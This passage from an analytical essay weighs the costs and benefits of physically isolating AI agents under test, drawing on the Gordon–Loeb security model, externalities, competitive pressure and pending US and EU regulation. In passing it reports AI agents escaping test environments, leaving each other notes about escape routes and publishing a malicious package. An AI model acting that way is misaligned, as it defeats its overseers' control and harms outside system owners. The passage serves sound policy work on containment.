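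When the researchers cut the phone off from the local network by turning off its Wi-Fi, it took about 35 seconds to reconnect through a backup cable. Until then, nobody could monitor its agent or send it a command. The backup was unusual, so other systems may recover faster. The same gap in monitoring can occur in a plant whenever an internal link fails, so the plant's controllers should refuse risky commands from any agent that can't be monitored.

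## Weighing the cost of isolation against the harm it prevents

Isolation costs money and takes away some of an agent's abilities, so it is worth having only where it prevents enough harm. An organisation should isolate an agent when

reduction in expected harm > added operating cost + value of lost capability.

Expected harm is the probability of an incident multiplied by the average damage, including damage to outsiders. The reduction from isolation is the expected harm under the present safeguards minus the expected harm under isolation. Some harm remains under isolation because people still carry files across. Operating cost covers the extra machines and the staff who inspect and move files, with one-off purchases spread over their years of use. Lost capability is the value of work that the agent can no longer do, or does later or less well. All these figures have to cover the same period,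 such as a year.

### Two illustrative examples

Every number in this table is invented.

| Estimate for one year | Laboratory testing hacking ability | Company with a customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful incident, connected | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a harmful incident, isolated | 2% | 1% |
| Average damage | $50 million | $2 million |
| Reduction in expected harm | $9 million | $180,000 |
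| Added operating cost | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Value of lost capability | $1 million | $3 million |
| Isolate? | Yes | No |

The laboratory loses little capability because most of its exercises can run on stored software. The company loses nearly all of the agent's value because the agent's job is to talk to customers. An incident would have to do about 17 times as much damage to justify isolation for the company as for the laboratory.

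The company still has cheaper options. It could cap refunds and give the agent access only to the record of the customer it is talking to. If those limits prevented $150,000 of expected harm and cost $70,000 a year, they would be worth having.

The laboratory should also consider cheaper options, which could change whether full isolation is worth its cost. Suppose a carefully filtered link costs $500,000 a year and reduces the chance of an incident from 20% to 5%. Full isolation would then cost another $2.5 million and prevent only another $1.5 million of expected harm, so the laboratory should choose the filter. Isolation would be worth the extra money if the chance of an incident with the filter were above 7%. At 10%, for example, isolation would prevent another $4 million of expected harm.

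The laboratory's decision therefore depends most on how often the cheaper barrier would fail. It can find out the price of servers, but it can't get a reliable estimate of that failure rate. OpenAI's rebuilt package server kept its agents off the internet for about a day in July. The best way to improve the estimate is probably to attack the barrier with capable agents before relying on it, as OpenAI later did.

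Average damage is almost as hard to estimate, because rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose a typical incident costs $1 million, but one in 200 costs $10 billion. The average is then about $51 million, nearly all of it from the disasters. If only one in 2,000 is a disaster, the average falls to about $6 million, and isolation is no longer worth its cost to the laboratory, even without the filter. Past incidents can't show which figure is right. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

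### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much to spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company protecting a set of information. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and v is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected loss is therefore vL. If the company spends a further z dollars on security, the chance of success falls to S(z, v). The company should choose z to maximise

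[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

A firm should keep spending on security until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, the expected loss is $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves it, preventing $200,000 of loss. The next $100,000 cuts it to a third of the original, preventing only about $67,000 more. The best amount is $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

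Gordon and Loeb examined two families of breach functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how effective the spending z is. In both, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For the second family, the best amount divided by vL equals ln(x)/x, where x = −αvL ln(v), and ln(x)/x is never greater than 1/e.

In the same family, the best amount to spend can be zero if a system is extremely vulnerable, because a modest sum barely reduces the risk. A laboratory whose test network has dozens of forgotten connections may likewise gain little by closing two of them.

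Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending fits air gaps poorly. It assumes that even a very small investment provides some protection, but a network with nine of its ten outside cables cut is still connected. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the optimal total spending as a share of expected loss. With an expected loss of $10 million, a fixed cost of $2 million would raise the limit on spending from 37% to 57% of that loss, if the investment is still worth making. The model also excludes catastrophic losses, and people would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid those.

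The model also has no separate term for lost capability, so z has to include it. That loss can be total, as in Gordon and Loeb's example of a completely invulnerable computer, which is buried in concrete thirty feet underground where nobody can use it.

### Functions that break the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit held for every breach function that met their general conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it does not. Willemson began with threats that enough money can remove completely, using the function

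S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where b is the cost of removing the threat. Suppose the expected loss is $10 million and b is also $10 million. As k approaches 2, the best amount approaches $5 million, or 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then showed how to adjust the function so that it meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and still needs the same spending. If the conditions are relaxed slightly, k can approach 1, and the best amount can approach 100%.

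*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper that Gordon and Loeb helped write, accepts that the 37% rule has exceptions. It also reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a wide range of other functions.

An air gap is closer to Willemson's starting assumption, because removing a network's last outside link closes that route completely. A laboratory should therefore not reject isolation merely because it costs more than 37% of the expected harm. The 37% limit is a better guide to measures that a laboratory can buy gradually, such as extra hours of monitoring.

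*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that come in bursts, where each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of the paper's simulations, this makes attacks two and a half times as frequent in the long run as they would otherwise be. A defender who spends more after an attack does better than one with a fixed budget.

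OpenAI's agents left each other notes about routes they had found, so escapes may also happen close together in time. A laboratory that can't justify permanent isolation might still disconnect its tests for two weeks after a serious alert, when another attempt is most likely.

### When other people bear the harm

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a laboratory deciding for itself may leave out those that fall on outsiders, which economists call externalities. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, for example, the owners of the 15 systems that ran it had to deal with the consequences.

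Suppose the expected harm is $10 million, of which the laboratory bears $2 million. Under the Gordon–Loeb limit, it makes sense to spend at most about $3.7 million if everyone's losses count, but only about $0.74 million if just the laboratory's do. A laboratory that considers only its own losses could therefore spend far too little, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The same thing happens in the hacking-test example, where isolation costs $3 million and prevents $9 million of harm. A laboratory that bears a fifth of that harm would prevent only $1.8 million of its own losses by isolating its agents. It will leave them connected unless it bears at least a third of the harm.

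A laboratory may bear more of the harm from an incident than its legal bills suggest. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to pause some of its own training, and such an incident can also drive away customers and staff. Legal liability could increase the laboratory's share of the harm further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The duty's effect on isolation would depend on who could sue and whether courts considered an open connection careless.

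### The cost of going first

A laboratory that isolates alone also bears the delay alone, as Adler pointed out. Suppose isolation would save each of two competing laboratories $4 million in harm that it would otherwise pay for, and would cost each $3 million. If only one isolates, it also loses $5 million in sales to the other. The results for one laboratory are:

| | Rival isolates | Rival stays connected |
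|---|---|---|
| It isolates | Gains $1 million | Loses $4 million |
| It stays connected | Gains $5 million | No change |

The laboratory earns more by staying connected, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay connected, although each would be $1 million better off if both isolated their systems. A rule that applied to both would solve this, but it would not stop a foreign competitor from taking their customers.

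Competitive pressure doesn't always stop companies from isolating their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted their models' internet access in 2026 without a law requiring it, and OpenAI accepted long delays. But both had just disclosed embarrassing incidents, and the pressure to restore access may grow as people forget them.

Voluntary agreements are a weak remedy because a company that breaks one may lose some trust but keeps whatever sales it gained. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with a controlled slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed. All three and the heads of Google, Meta and NVIDIA also signed an accord with President Trump in September. The accord relies mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their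 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill does not require physical separation, and a software command could satisfy its requirements.

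Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

The bill might not cover the incident that preceded it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the attack involved an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends once an agent escapes that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could easily argue that the exclusion still applies.

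Even if the bill applied, it would do little to encourage isolation. It would fine companies for lacking an off switch or ignoring an order, so a company with a working switch could still leave its test agents connected to the internet.

### The European inquiries

The European Union's AI Act could affect the decision more. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information.

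Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. KultureGeek's account of these duties includes no requirement for physical separation. A violation can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. If courts accept that reading, a laboratory could avoid the rules during testing by keeping its agents contained.

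This could change the laboratory's decision in the earlier example. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine after each incident adds $15 million to the $10 million that an average incident costs the laboratory. Isolation would then save the laboratory $4.5 million a year instead of $1.8 million, more than the $3 million that isolation costs.

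### Mandatory incident reporting

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most powerful AI models and include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, would create national reporting rules and require reviews by independent organisations. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that one of the bill's sponsors hoped for a committee hearing in November. By late November the other sponsor had outlined changes that would let states keep stricter rules, but had not published the revised text.

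Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also require reports of major incidents. The bill would apply only to the largest developers. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Published summaries of these laws and bills mention no requirement for physical separation.

Reporting could still encourage isolation indirectly. Customers and insurers would learn which laboratories had lost control of an agent, so an escape would cost a laboratory more. Regulators would also get better evidence on how often each kind of barrier fails, which is the estimate that most affects the laboratory's decision.

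A poorly designed reporting rule could discourage laboratories from looking for incidents. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report after it "becomes aware" of one, so a company that never checks its logs might have nothing to report. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched old records. A reporting law would work better if it also required regular searches.

Another bill, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The escapes at OpenAI happened before that stage, during training and internal tests. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because the president is a Republican, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The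 New Congress* (2026).

### The case against requiring isolation

A law could require isolation, but much of the cost would be the same for a small developer as for a large one. If isolation costs $3 million a year, that is 0.3% of a $1 billion research budget but 15% of a $20 million one. Some start-ups would give up developing agents, which would leave the largest companies with less competition.

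Several proposals exempt small companies. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous year. But an agent's hacking skill doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, and a small company can download an open model that is only months behind the best. A threshold based on what the agent can do would reflect the danger better, though somebody would have to test each agent first.

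Isolation could also slow AI safety research. Researchers would wait longer for each new tool, and a mandate could end some independent tests if developers refused to give outside testers the model itself. The Kill Switch Act exempts systems used only for academic or non-commercial purposes. An isolation law could include the same exemption, but some dangerous tests would then still run on networked systems.

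A mandate might also create false confidence. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and then stop competing to do better. Thierer was discussing off switches, but the warning applies at least as well to air gaps, because their owners have often trusted them too much.

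These objections are strongest against a rule for all agents, which would also ruin the customer-service agent in the earlier example. They are weaker against a rule limited to hacking tests with reduced safeguards, where isolation removes less of the agent's value and outsiders bear much of the harm. Such a rule could require a result instead of a method, such as that an agent under test cannot reach any unapproved computer. Inspectors would then have to try to break out themselves, using agents at least as skilled as the ones under test.
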